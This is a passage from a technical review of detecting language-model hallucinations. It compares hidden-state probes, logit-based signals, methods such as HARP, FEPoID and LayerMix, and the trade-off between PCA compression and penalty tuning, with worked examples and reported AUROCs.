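| Best hidden layer | 0.01 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Top 2 logits ("Yes" and "No") | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.78 |
| As many top logits as the model has layers | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Fifteen times as many | 0.03 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

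Fedzechkina and colleagues count 33 to 41 layers in the models, so the last row uses 500 to 600 logits out of a far larger vocabulary. These logits predict colour and shape as well as the best hidden layer does, and noise nearly as well. Two logits are almost useless for everything except noise, which directly affects the model's answer. Most of the loss therefore happens when the logits are cut down rather than in the projection. The experiment concerns the contents of images, so it doesn't show that a few hundred logits would also reveal factual errors. Outsiders also couldn't fully exploit this with many commercial models, which expose only the top 20 logits. When the researchers imitated that limit, colour accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.36.

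Some detectors already use more of the output than perplexity or average entropy does. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compares all of an answer's token entropies with the distribution in answers without hallucinations, so it uses the distribution's shape as well as its average. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (2025) trains a classifier on a matrix with one row of next-token probabilities for each token of text. Either method would be a fairer test of what the output contains.

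### An error signal that barely moves the logits

Information can survive the projection and still become very hard to use. Singular value decomposition shows how. It writes the matrix W as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns v_i of V are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ_i in descending order. Moving a hidden state one unit along v_i moves the logits by a distance of σ_i, so σ_i measures how strongly the logits respond to that direction.

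Suppose a toy model has three hidden dimensions, three vocabulary tokens and an output projection with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01. If the singular directions are the coordinate axes, the logits are 10·h_1, h_2 and 0.01·h_3. The hidden state (0.3, 1, 0) gives logits of 3 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne, so Canberra has a probability of 0.844 and the distribution has an entropy of 0.524.

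Suppose h_3 averages 0 when the model is right and 2 when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The shift of 2 units moves the third logit by only 0.02, so Canberra's probability falls to 0.843 and the entropy rises to 0.527. Raising h_1 by 0.05 moves the first logit by 0.5 and lowers the entropy to 0.386, which is about sixty times as large a change in entropy. If h_1 varies at all between questions for reasons unrelated to errors, we can learn almost nothing about h_3 from the entropy.

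A probe on the hidden state with weights of (0, 0, 1) separates the two groups by four standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998 if both are normally distributed.

A probe on the raw logits could match this in exact arithmetic, but only with a weight of 100 on the third logit, which would make a penalty on squared weights 10,000 times as large. The 16-bit format bfloat16 represents numbers between 8 and 16 in steps of 0.0625, so rounding could also erase a change of 0.02 in a logit of 10.

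Lee and colleagues similarly found that linear probes can read the mean-shift direction in real hidden states, even though it accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. But variance measures how far the states spread along a direction, not how strongly the output projection responds to it.

### HARP: classifying from the directions the output neglects

In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a detector on the idea that the error signal lies mainly in directions with small singular values. They use the singular values of the output projection W to split the hidden space into two perpendicular parts. The part with large singular values, the "semantic subspace", largely determines the next token. The rest is the "reasoning subspace". In theory, its singular values would all be exactly zero, but exact zeros are rare, so they use the directions with the smallest 5% of singular values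 instead. The split depends only on W, so it needs no labels.

The detector works as follows:

1. It takes the final hidden state of each token in the question and answer.
2. It computes the state's coordinates along the trailing directions, h·v_(k+1) to h·v_d, where d is the length of the state and k is 95% of d.
3. A two-layer neural network with 1,024 internal units turns these coordinates into a hallucination score for the token.
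4. The highest token score becomes the score of the whole answer.

Hu and colleagues trained the network on answers sampled from the model, and counted an answer as correct if its wording or meaning was close enough to the reference. They tried subspaces of 32 to 1,024 dimensions and found that 256 worked best. They describe this as about 5% of the hidden state, although it is 7% of the 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B and 6% of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

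Their AUROCs on four question-answering datasets compare with the best of six other methods as follows:

| Model and detector | NQ Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARP | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.928 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best alternative | 0.789 | 0.644 | 0.853 | 0.748 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | 0.894 | 0.885 | 0.929 | 0.866 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, best alternative | 0.627 | 0.714 | 0.763 | 0.824 |

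HARP trains on correctness labels, while the six alternatives, including perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore, do not. Its margins over them therefore include the benefit of supervision and can't be credited to the choice of subspace.

In an ablation on NQ Open and TruthfulQA, Hu and colleagues replaced the trailing directions with an equal number chosen at random from the same decomposition, and AUROC fell by 0.127 to 0.299. Using the same number of features without projection lowered it by 0.150 to 0.211. For a fixed number of dimensions, then, the trailing directions carry much more readable information about errors than most other directions.

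The ablation doesn't include a probe on the whole final hidden state. Keeping the right 6% of the state is clearly better than keeping the wrong 6%, but it may be no better than keeping everything. This omission is serious because Rathmayr and colleagues found that their uncompressed probe slightly outperformed the compressed one once they had tuned its penalty.

Hu and colleagues call a question "known" if at least one of the model's sampled answers is correct, and "unknown" if all of them are wrong. They trained on 75% of the known questions and tested on the other 25% and all the unknown ones. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing questions that the model can't answer, even if it was poor at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) later tested that ability separately.

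HARP only partly supports the usual explanation. It supports a limited version of the claim about the projection, because a signal in directions with small singular values barely affects the logits, much as in the toy example. But HARP reads the last layer and reaches about 0.93 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.94 that Bhatnagar and colleagues' middle-layer detector reached with Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset (with different labels and a different test set). If the last few layers had discarded most of the signal, HARP should not work this well.

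### How neglected directions can still affect confidence

To check that the trailing directions have little effect on the output, Hu and colleagues removed them from the final hidden state and recomputed the logits. The tokens that the model would have chosen stayed at or near the top of the ranking. This supports the claim that the trailing directions rarely change which token ranks first. Hu and colleagues also take it as confirmation that the model's reasoning occupies one subspace and its choice of words another, but the test doesn't identify what the trailing directions represent.

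These directions can also change how confident the model is without changing which token it ranks highest. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2's output projection drop almost to zero at around the 755th of 768. Some feed-forward neurons, which the paper calls entropy neurons, write almost exclusively to the last few directions. They add large amounts to the hidden state but have almost no direct effect on the logits.

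The indirect effect comes from the final normalization. When a neuron makes the hidden state longer, the normalization divides every entry by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together. This flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the mechanism by training versions of GPT-2 without normalization. Switching off the top three such neurons changed the prediction loss in the ordinary models but had almost no effect in those without normalization.

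If the toy example includes normalization, so that the model rescales each hidden state to the same length before the projection, the shift of 2 units in h_3 lowers Canberra's probability from 0.84 to 0.61, even though the third logit still hardly moves. The effect is this large mainly because the example has only three dimensions. In a state of 4,096 entries with a typical size of 1, the same shift would change the length by only 0.05%, so a neuron must add a very large value to have a noticeable effect.

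Hu and colleagues' check could not have detected this, because it leaves the scaling of the remaining entries unchanged and is based on the ranking of tokens, which uniform scaling wouldn't alter anyway. Some of the information HARP uses may therefore already affect entropy and perplexity.

### Reading a model and asking it

Rathmayr and colleagues compared probes with the same models' stated verdicts, using the same input format and numerical precision for both. They scored each verdict as the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asked whether anything lacked support. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.879 to 0.894, compared with 0.418 to 0.728 for the verdicts. The smallest difference for any one model was 0.166, with a 95% interval of 0.146 to 0.186.

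The Qwen models' verdicts improved with size, from 0.661 for the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.728 for the 14-billion-parameter one, but no model's verdicts scored close to its probe. The smallest model almost never favoured "Yes", so its F1 was 0.239 at the default threshold. The 0.418 came from Llama-3.1-8B.

These results all depend on a single prompt, which contained no examples and which Rathmayr and colleagues did not adapt to each model. They treat the verdict scores as lower bounds on what prompting could achieve and suggest that an unsuitable prompt could explain Llama's score of 0.418. Better prompts might narrow the gap considerably.

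The probe also had 15,090 labelled responses to learn from. Labels could not have helped the verdict much in its present form, because it is a single number and rescaling it doesn't change its AUROC. At most, they could reverse the ranking, which would raise Llama's AUROC from 0.418 to 0.582. The readout would have to keep more than one number to benefit further.

The comparison is strong evidence that hidden states contain information about errors that is missing from a simple verdict. It is only weak evidence that the projection loses this information, because the verdict comes from a different token, after extra instructions, and from the last layer instead of a middle one. A probe on the full set of logits at the point where the model answers "Yes" or "No" would help separate these factors.

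### Confidence before the last layer

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, measured confidence at intermediate layers without training a probe. They used the logit lens, which sends an intermediate hidden state straight through the final normalization and output projection, as if the remaining layers did nothing. If z is the normalized state and w_c is the row of W for the token with the highest logit, their confidence score is

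g(z) = (w_c·z)² / |z|²

The score is high when the state points strongly in the direction of its top-ranked token. It was tested as a predictor of correct answers on four sets of reasoning questions, using the last three layers of three models with 1, 3 and 14 billion parameters.

The AUROC, averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, is about 0.67 at the last layer, 0.65 one layer earlier and 0.61 two layers earlier. The last layer is best in nine combinations. Two of the three exceptions come from the largest model, where the second-last layer beat the last by 0.743 to 0.712 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.779 to 0.756 on the algebra questions of AQuA. AQuA has only 254 questions, so an AUROC near 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.03. The third exception is the smallest model on AQuA, where every layer scores close to chance.

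These results support the claim that information about correctness exists before the last layer, but only for the layers just before it, because Liu and colleagues report no AUROCs for the middle layers. For this score, the information usually becomes easier to read towards the output, so the results don't support the claim that it becomes harder.

The disagreement with the probe results probably comes from the readout. A probe learns new weights for each layer, while the logit lens applies the same output projection to every layer, although that projection was trained for the last one. Liu and colleagues note that the estimates become less reliable in earlier layers, where states are less aligned with the model's final predictions. Their score also comes from the logits and the length of the normalized state, yet it predicts correctness in most of the combinations, so the projection must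 keep some information about the model's uncertainty.

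## Choosing a layer or combining several

A middle layer's advantage over the last layer is useful only if a developer can find a good layer without seeing the test results. Using the halfway layer requires no search, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments it achieved about two thirds of the oracle layer's lead over the last layer. A developer can pursue the rest by searching for a better single layer, or by combining several layers so that the exact choice matters less.

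In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of searching for a layer. In the free-generation setting, they trained a small neural network at every layer on the hidden state of the last generated token. Each question-answering dataset supplied 9,000 training examples, 1,000 validation examples and between 7,405 and 10,000 test questions. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly or if a language model judged it correct.

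### Rules for picking one layer

Each rule rests on a guess about why middle layers work. Effective rank follows from the guess that good layers hold rich and varied information. It starts from a matrix with one hidden state per row, takes the matrix's singular values σ_k, and converts them to shares p_k = σ_k / Σσ. The effective rank is then

exp( −Σ p_k log p_k )

The rule selects the layer with the highest effective rank, which is 10 for ten equal singular values and close to 1 when one value dominates. It uses no labels, so variation unrelated to errors counts as much as variation related to them.

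The hidden states of successive tokens form a path with steps v_t = h_t − h_(t−1), and curvature is the average angle between one step and the next. The rule selects the layer with the lowest curvature, on the guess that that layer has compressed away redundant information.

Three rules use correctness labels. The simplest is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the lowest log loss on the validation examples. The other two use the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the probe's weights changed. Relative gradient norm is the length of the gradient divided by the length of the weight vector. Signal-to-noise ratio is the gradient's squared mean divided by its variance, so it is high when different examples push the weights in the same direction. Both rules come from earlier work on choosing which layers to fine-tune, and both pick the layer with the highest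 value. This is questionable for the gradient norm, because a probe that fits badly can also have a large gradient.

The last two rules use intrinsic dimension.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Wang and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of a layer's hidden states with the two-nearest-neighbour method, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the points lie. For example, points on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 2 because two coordinates are enough to locate them on the sheet.

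For each hidden state, let r_1 and r_2 be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours among the other examples. Suppose the points fill d dimensions with even density, at least out to the second neighbour. Once we know r_2, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r_2. The ratio r_2/r_1 exceeds some number m exactly when the nearest neighbour lies inside the smaller ball of radius r_2/m. Because the volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d,

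P(r_2/r_1 > m) = (r_2/m)^d / r_2^d = m^(−d)

The distance r_2 cancels, so the method works in dense and sparse regions alike. Taking logarithms gives

−log P(r_2/r_1 > m) = d · log m

which is a straight line through the origin with slope d. To estimate d, one computes the ratio for every hidden state, finds what share of the ratios exceeds each value, plots minus the logarithm of that share against the logarithm of the value, and fits a line.

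The median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only 1.07 in ten. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the two neighbours are almost equally far away.

Researchers first used this quantity as a score for detecting hallucinations. In 2024, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang estimated the dimension around each answer, hypothesizing that truthful answers have more structured hidden states. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this local intrinsic dimension did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.530 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues instead compute one dimension for a whole dataset at each layer and use it only to choose where to put a trained probe.

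### The first effective peak

Selecting the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension often means choosing a very late one. Wang and colleagues found that the dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and again near the output, and that the second peak is often higher. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects the return of word-level detail before the model predicts a token.

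Their rule, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID), therefore takes the first peak that passes a check. The check looks ahead over a window of w layers:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer.
2. List the local maxima from the shallowest to the deepest.
3. Discard a peak if the dimension rises at every step from the layer after it to the end of the window, and ends up higher than the peak.
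4. Select the first peak that remains, or the shallowest one if none does.

Here is an invented curve for a 12-layer model, as an illustration:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 19 |

The local maxima are at layers 2, 6 and 11. With w = 3, the window after layer 2 contains 10, 12 and 15. These values rise at every step and end above layer 2's value of 11, so the rule rejects layer 2. In the window after layer 6, the values fall from 17 to 15 to 14, so the rule selects layer 6. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would have given layer 11.

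A longer window makes the check weaker, because a single drop anywhere in the window is enough for a peak to pass. With w = 5, the window after layer 2 extends to the small drop at layer 7, so the rule would select layer 2. Wang and colleagues set w to 7 for most models and to 3 for the smallest. They report that w barely affects the results, except that larger windows did visibly better on TriviaQA when they read the end of the first sentence.

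### How the rules compare

The question-answering averages cover five datasets. Three of them (CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA) supply a passage with each question, and two (HotpotQA and TriviaQA) supply only the question. The summarization averages cover HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail. All the figures are AUROCs for a probe at the selected layer, on the last generated token:

| Selection rule | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
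|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.6080 | 0.7711 |
| Validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |
| Curvature | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.5708 | 0.7409 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.5767 | 0.7297 |
| Effective rank | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.5924 | 0.7009 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.5501 | 0.7098 |

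On questions, the worst rule scores more than 0.11 below the best for both models. This gap is several times the difference between the last layer and the oracle layer in Lee and colleagues' study.

However, FEPoID's lead over validation loss on Llama is only 0.0003, which is too small to be evidence of a difference. If the classes are balanced, an AUROC near 0.73 on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 0.006, or 0.0025 for the average over five test sets. Larger differences on individual datasets also cancel out in the average. FEPoID scored 0.021 higher on SQuAD and 0.013 higher on HotpotQA, but 0.035 lower on TriviaQA and the same on CoQA. Its lead on Mistral is larger, at 0.0074.

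Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more Llama models and then with a different token position. Across all ten cases, FEPoID has the higher average in nine, by between 0.0003 and 0.0074. The exception is Llama-3.2-1B, where validation loss scored higher, 0.7105 to 0.7061. The nine wins are weaker evidence than the count suggests, because all ten cases use the same five datasets and four of the five models are Llamas.

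FEPoID selects a layer without labels, but training the probe requires them, so anyone who can use FEPoID could usually also compute a validation loss. FEPoID also saves little time. For all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it took about 10 seconds, compared with 30 for training every probe and computing its loss. It could be more useful when labels are too scarce to spare any for validation, because the dimension can be estimated from unlabelled answers. That case remains untested, since every experiment had at least 7,200 labelled training examples.

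The evidence for FEPoID is stronger on summarization. It scored highest on both datasets with both models, and it beat validation loss by 0.017 on Llama and 0.060 on Mistral. Validation loss ranked only fourth and fifth, possibly because log loss penalizes overconfident probabilities even when the ranking is good, while AUROC measures only the ranking. Selecting the layer by its validation AUROC would remove that mismatch, but the seven rules don't include it. They also don't include taking the halfway layer, which is the obvious baseline for any rule that needs more computation. An automatic consistency checker, TrueTeacher, labeled the summaries, and a score of 0.608 is too low for most uses however the layer is chosen.

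The evidence for the explanation behind FEPoID is weaker than the evidence for the rule. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the selected layer and at the three layers on either side. The probe at the selected layer predicted correctness best on three datasets and was within 0.003 of the best on the other two. On PsiLoQA, though, AUROC fell from 0.885 at the selected layer to 0.792 at the next and then recovered to 0.856. One layer usually changes the hidden state only slightly, so a swing this large probably reflects an unstable fit. If abstract meaning were concentrated at the selected layer, that layer should also be the best for identifying a news article's topic, but all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984 on that task.

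A more encouraging test, on images, shows that FEPoID doesn't just select the middle of any network. In a vision transformer that classifies photographs, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer, much as Alain and Bengio had found for an older type of network, and FEPoID selected the second-last layer.

### Reading the end of the first sentence

Part of the difference between the two models in the table comes from how they finish their answers. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often continues to the 30-token limit. When asked in what corner of Missouri a radio station is located, Llama answered "The Ozark Mountains", repeated this in a full sentence, and ran out of tokens while repeating it again.

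A rambling ending makes the last token's hidden state less useful to a probe. That state mostly serves to predict the next word, so if the text breaks off after "located in the Ozark Mountains of", much of the state concerns which place name could follow. Attention can still bring in information about the original answer, but the probe has to separate it from unrelated information. The last token also differs arbitrarily between answers, since one may break off at a preposition and another at a comma, which adds variation unrelated to correctness.

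Wang and colleagues' remedy, first-sentence truncation, uses the hidden state at the end of the first sentence. A short program finds the first full stop that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or an initial, without needing the reference answer or a second model. Cutting the later text doesn't change the hidden state at that full stop.

With FEPoID selecting the layer, truncation raised the average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 on Llama and from 0.853 to 0.869 on Mistral. The gain of 0.150 on Llama is larger than the gap between the best and worst selection rules, and it made Llama's errors slightly easier to detect than Mistral's. Selecting the layer by validation loss gained as much, reaching 0.8748 on Llama against FEPoID's 0.8752. As in Rathmayr and colleagues' study, the choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. Detection improved, but the intrinsic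 dimension at the selected layers hardly changed. The height of a peak in intrinsic dimension therefore indicates little about how easily errors can be detected, and only its position is useful.

Truncation can also change the answer. Asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No." but concluded a few sentences later that the answer was yes. A probe at the first full stop reads a wrong answer, while the label for the complete text would probably be "correct", so the label has to refer to the same text as the probe. Truncation also suits only short answers that begin with the main claim. An unsupported statement in the fourth sentence of a summary comes after the point where the probe reads, and Wang and colleagues ran their summarization tests without truncation.

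### Averaging probes from neighbouring layers

LayerMix, Lee and colleagues' method, doesn't commit to a single layer. It has three steps:

1. At each layer, fit a logistic regression with a strong penalty and measure its AUROC by five-fold cross-validation within the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest AUROC.
3. Train a separate probe on each of the five, using all the training data, and average their predicted probabilities.

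The selected layers usually form a block. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, they were layers 17 to 21. These are the AUROCs in the paired-example setting, averaged over three models:

| Layers used | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
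| LayerMix, five layers | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

LayerMix's lead of 0.002 over the oracle is statistically significant in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset but too small to matter in practice. Lee and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid needing an oracle. Its lead of 0.013 over the halfway layer is more useful. At a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations, they estimate that LayerMix raises 15% to 20% fewer false alarms than the halfway layer. The search adds about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples, and a deployed detector gets all five hidden states from the same run of the model.

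The gain over one good layer is small because the probes make similar mistakes. If the errors of K probes all have variance s² and any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging five probes with an illustrative correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by only 8%. Adding distant layers would lower the correlation, but some of those layers are poor detectors. Averaging all layers scores 0.026 below LayerMix on TruthfulQA, where early layers do badly, and 0.001 above it on FaithDial, where early layers do nearly as well as late ones.

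The number of layers hardly matters, since using three, seven or ten gave scores of 0.952 or 0.953. How the layers are ranked matters more. Choosing the five layers with the class averages furthest apart, relative to the spread within each class, gave 0.943, hardly better than the halfway layer. Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix matched or beat the oracle in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset.

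The one-layer row of Lee and colleagues' ablation repeats the oracle's scores, so they report no separate result for a single layer chosen by cross-validation. Without that result, it is hard to tell how much of LayerMix's success comes from averaging and how much from ranking the layers well.

### Learning how to combine layers

Averaging gives each selected layer the same weight for every answer. Cross-layer attention probing (CLAP), which Suresh and colleagues proposed in 2025, learns weights that depend on the answer. It passes each layer's hidden state through a learned projection, adds a code for the layer's position, and processes the result with a two-block transformer. The transformer's attention combines information from different layers of the same model, rather than from different tokens as usual. For example, CLAP could rely mainly on layer 14 for one answer and layer 20 for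 another.

In Lee and colleagues' test, CLAP scored 0.928, above the last layer's 0.918 but below the halfway layer's 0.941. The test put CLAP at a disadvantage in two ways. CLAP was designed for answers that a model generates, but Lee and colleagues ran it on paired examples. They also used three-fold cross-validation for CLAP and five-fold for LayerMix, so on TruthfulQA CLAP trained on about 2,760 examples and LayerMix on about 3,310. LayerMix's lead over CLAP shrank as the datasets grew, from 0.046 on TruthfulQA (the smallest) to 0.022 on FaithDial and 0.009 on HaluEval (the largest). This would be expected if CLAP mainly needed more data.

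Joining the hidden states of several layers into one long vector gives mixed results. When Lee and colleagues joined an early, a middle and a late layer, a logistic probe scored 0.870, well below a probe on any one of the three. *PARALLAX* reports better results from joining layers in the upper part of the model. Across twelve models, a probe on the joined states averaged 0.718 on TruthfulQA and 0.883 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. A probe on one layer chosen by cross-validation averaged 0.706 and 0.879. Even these small gains may not come from combining layers, because the joined version averaged over the response's tokens, while the single-layer version used only the last token. The paper's main method, which used the differences between pairs of layers, did no better than either probe on HaluBench (0.879) and worse than both on TruthfulQA (0.669).

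Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, also track how the hidden state changes, but reduce each change to one number. For a given token and layer, the update is Δh = h_ℓ − h_(ℓ−1). The method measures how far this update points towards the hidden state h_j of each token j in the context:

p_j = (Δh · h_j) / |h_j|

A softmax turns these values into a distribution over tokens. The layer's attention scores, averaged over its heads, give a second distribution. The ICR score (Information Contribution to Residual Stream) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, computed over the 20 tokens with the most attention. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

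Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention produced most of the update and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward step did. This interpretation is loose because attention adds transformed versions of other tokens' states, so an update can come entirely from attention and still point away from the original states.

Averaging the scores over tokens leaves one number per layer, and a network with fewer than 16,000 weights classifies these numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the input is 28 numbers instead of the 3,584 in a hidden state, so the method discards nearly all the information in each state. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the method still beat SAPLMA in ten of twelve combinations of three models and four datasets. SAPLMA won the other two, both on TriviaQA, by 0.823 to 0.768 with Qwen2.5 and by 0.765 to 0.733 with Llama-3. Zhang and colleagues don't specify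 which layer SAPLMA read, so a poor choice of layer may partly explain its ten losses.

They also removed the early, middle or deep third of the layers from the Gemma-2 probe. Removing the middle third reduced performance most on three datasets, by 0.056 to 0.099. On HaluEval, removing the deep third reduced it most, by 0.115. The middle layers are therefore important for this method too, but the deep layers contribute information of their own.

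Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.578 for the ICR Probe in their main comparison. As with CLAP, they tested it on paired examples instead of generated answers, and they state that the result doesn't contradict the probe's published scores. Their appendix reports an AUROC of 0.798 for a version that replaces the ICR scores with the changes in length and direction between adjacent layers. Neither figure shows how the original method would compare with LayerMix on generated answers.

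ACT-ViT, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids choosing either a layer or a token. It treats an answer's hidden states as an image, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. Each position holds a whole hidden state, where a photograph would have three colour values. The classifier is modelled on the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, converts each patch to a vector and combines the vectors through attention. It can therefore learn patterns that span several layers and tokens, but its large input makes overfitting a greater risk. A 20-token answer from a 32-layer model with 4,096-entry states comes to about 2.6 million numbers, 640 times the input of an ordinary probe on one hidden state. The baseline called "ACT" in *PARALLAX*, which scores close to chance, is an unrelated method.

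## Compression without labels

ACT-ViT gives its classifier millions of numbers and relies on training to find the useful ones. A developer can instead compress the hidden states before training the classifier. The usual method that needs no labels is principal component analysis (PCA). A developer can fit PCA on answers that nobody has marked as right or wrong, and save the labelled answers for training the classifier.

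### PCA and a linear probe make one dot product

PCA finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions, the principal components, are the eigenvectors of the states' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Keeping only the first k components reduces each state from d numbers to k.

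Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each with a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The first principal component is their sum divided by √2, with a variance of 9, and the second is their difference divided by √2, with a variance of 1. Keeping only the first retains 90% of the variance. But if only the difference between the entries distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones, the compressed state contains no information about errors.

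Rathmayr and colleagues build their probe in three steps. They rescale every entry of the averaged hidden state by its mean μ and standard deviation σ in the training set, project the result onto 512 components (the columns of a matrix P), and fit a logistic regression with weights w and a constant b:

p = sigmoid( w · Pᵀ((h − μ)/σ) + b )

All the operations inside the sigmoid are linear, so they combine into one:

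p = sigmoid( v·h + c ), where v = (Pw)/σ and c = b − v·μ

The division by σ is entry by entry. Applying the finished detector takes less than half a millisecond, while the observer model takes 60 to 198 milliseconds to process the text, so compression saves almost no time at this stage. It can't add information either. It only affects training, where it limits v to combinations of 512 directions.

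With 15,090 training answers, the compressed probe on Qwen2.5-14B has about 29 answers for each of its 513 free parameters, while the full probe has fewer than three for each of its 5,121. The matrix P contains another 2.6 million numbers, but PCA computes them without using the labels, so they can't fit noise in the labels.

### A substitute for a stronger penalty

Rathmayr and colleagues measured the effect by training probes on the same middle-layer states at several widths, all with the default penalty (C = 1). These are the AUROCs on the 2,700 test responses of RAGTruth:

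| What the probe is fitted to | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| 1,024 components | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.882 |
| 512 components | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |
| 256 components | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.881 |

Reducing the states to 512 components raises AUROC by 0.028 to 0.102. The uncompressed probes overfit badly. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers and 0.801 on the test answers. Across the four observers, the gap between training and test AUROC is 0.087 to 0.202 without compression and 0.009 to 0.013 with it. Overfitting also makes the smallest observer look like the best, and compression reverses this order.

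The AUROC changes by at most 0.007 between 256 and 1,024 components, so it is less of a concern than usual that Rathmayr and colleagues chose 512 using test results.

They then tuned the penalty on the full hidden state instead of compressing it. They tried 11 penalty strengths, chose one using only the training data, and evaluated on the test set once. The uncompressed probes now scored 0.886 to 0.900. Each scored 0.006 to 0.010 higher than the 512-component probe on the same observer, and none of the four confidence intervals for these differences included zero. Tuning the penalty made almost no difference to the compressed probes.

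Compression and a stronger penalty have much the same effect here, and the penalty works slightly better. Comparing compressed and full states at the default penalty would show a large benefit from compression, even though compression does slightly worse than a properly tuned baseline.

The reason is easiest to see in least-squares regression, where the effect of a penalty on squared weights has an exact formula. If λ_j is the sum of the squared coordinates along component j and α is the strength of the penalty, the penalty multiplies the fitted weight on that component by

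λ_j / (λ_j + α)

PCA multiplies it by 1 if it keeps the component and by 0 if it doesn't. With α = 1 and four components, the comparison might look like this:

| λ_j | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier from the penalty | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Multiplier from keeping two components | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods largely preserve the weights on directions where the states vary a lot and suppress the rest. The penalty does this gradually, so the probe can still make some use of a low-variance direction that predicts errors well. Logistic regression has no equally simple formula for this shrinkage, but its penalty also shrinks the weights on low-variance directions most.

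A result from Lee and colleagues fits this explanation. Before fitting a logistic regression, they whitened the hidden states, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance. This removes the penalty's preference for high-variance directions, and AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790.

Rathmayr and colleagues kept the compressed probe as their standard version because it doesn't require tuning a penalty. They had decided in advance to change it only for a gain of more than 0.015. A strong penalty also has a practical drawback, because it shrinks the weights and so pushes all the probabilities towards 0.5. When they averaged the Qwen2.5-14B probe's score with LettuceDetect's, replacing the compressed probe with the tuned, uncompressed one lowered F1 at the fixed threshold by 0.011 but didn't lower AUROC.

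### Changing the layer and the width separately

All the widths in Rathmayr and colleagues' sweep use a middle layer, so it doesn't show how much a compressed middle-layer probe owes to its layer. Lee and colleagues varied both. On instruction-tuned models in the paired-example setting, they trained a small neural network on the last layer and on the oracle layer, with and without PCA to 64 dimensions:

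| Layer read | Full hidden state | 64 components | Cost of compression |
|---|---|---|---|
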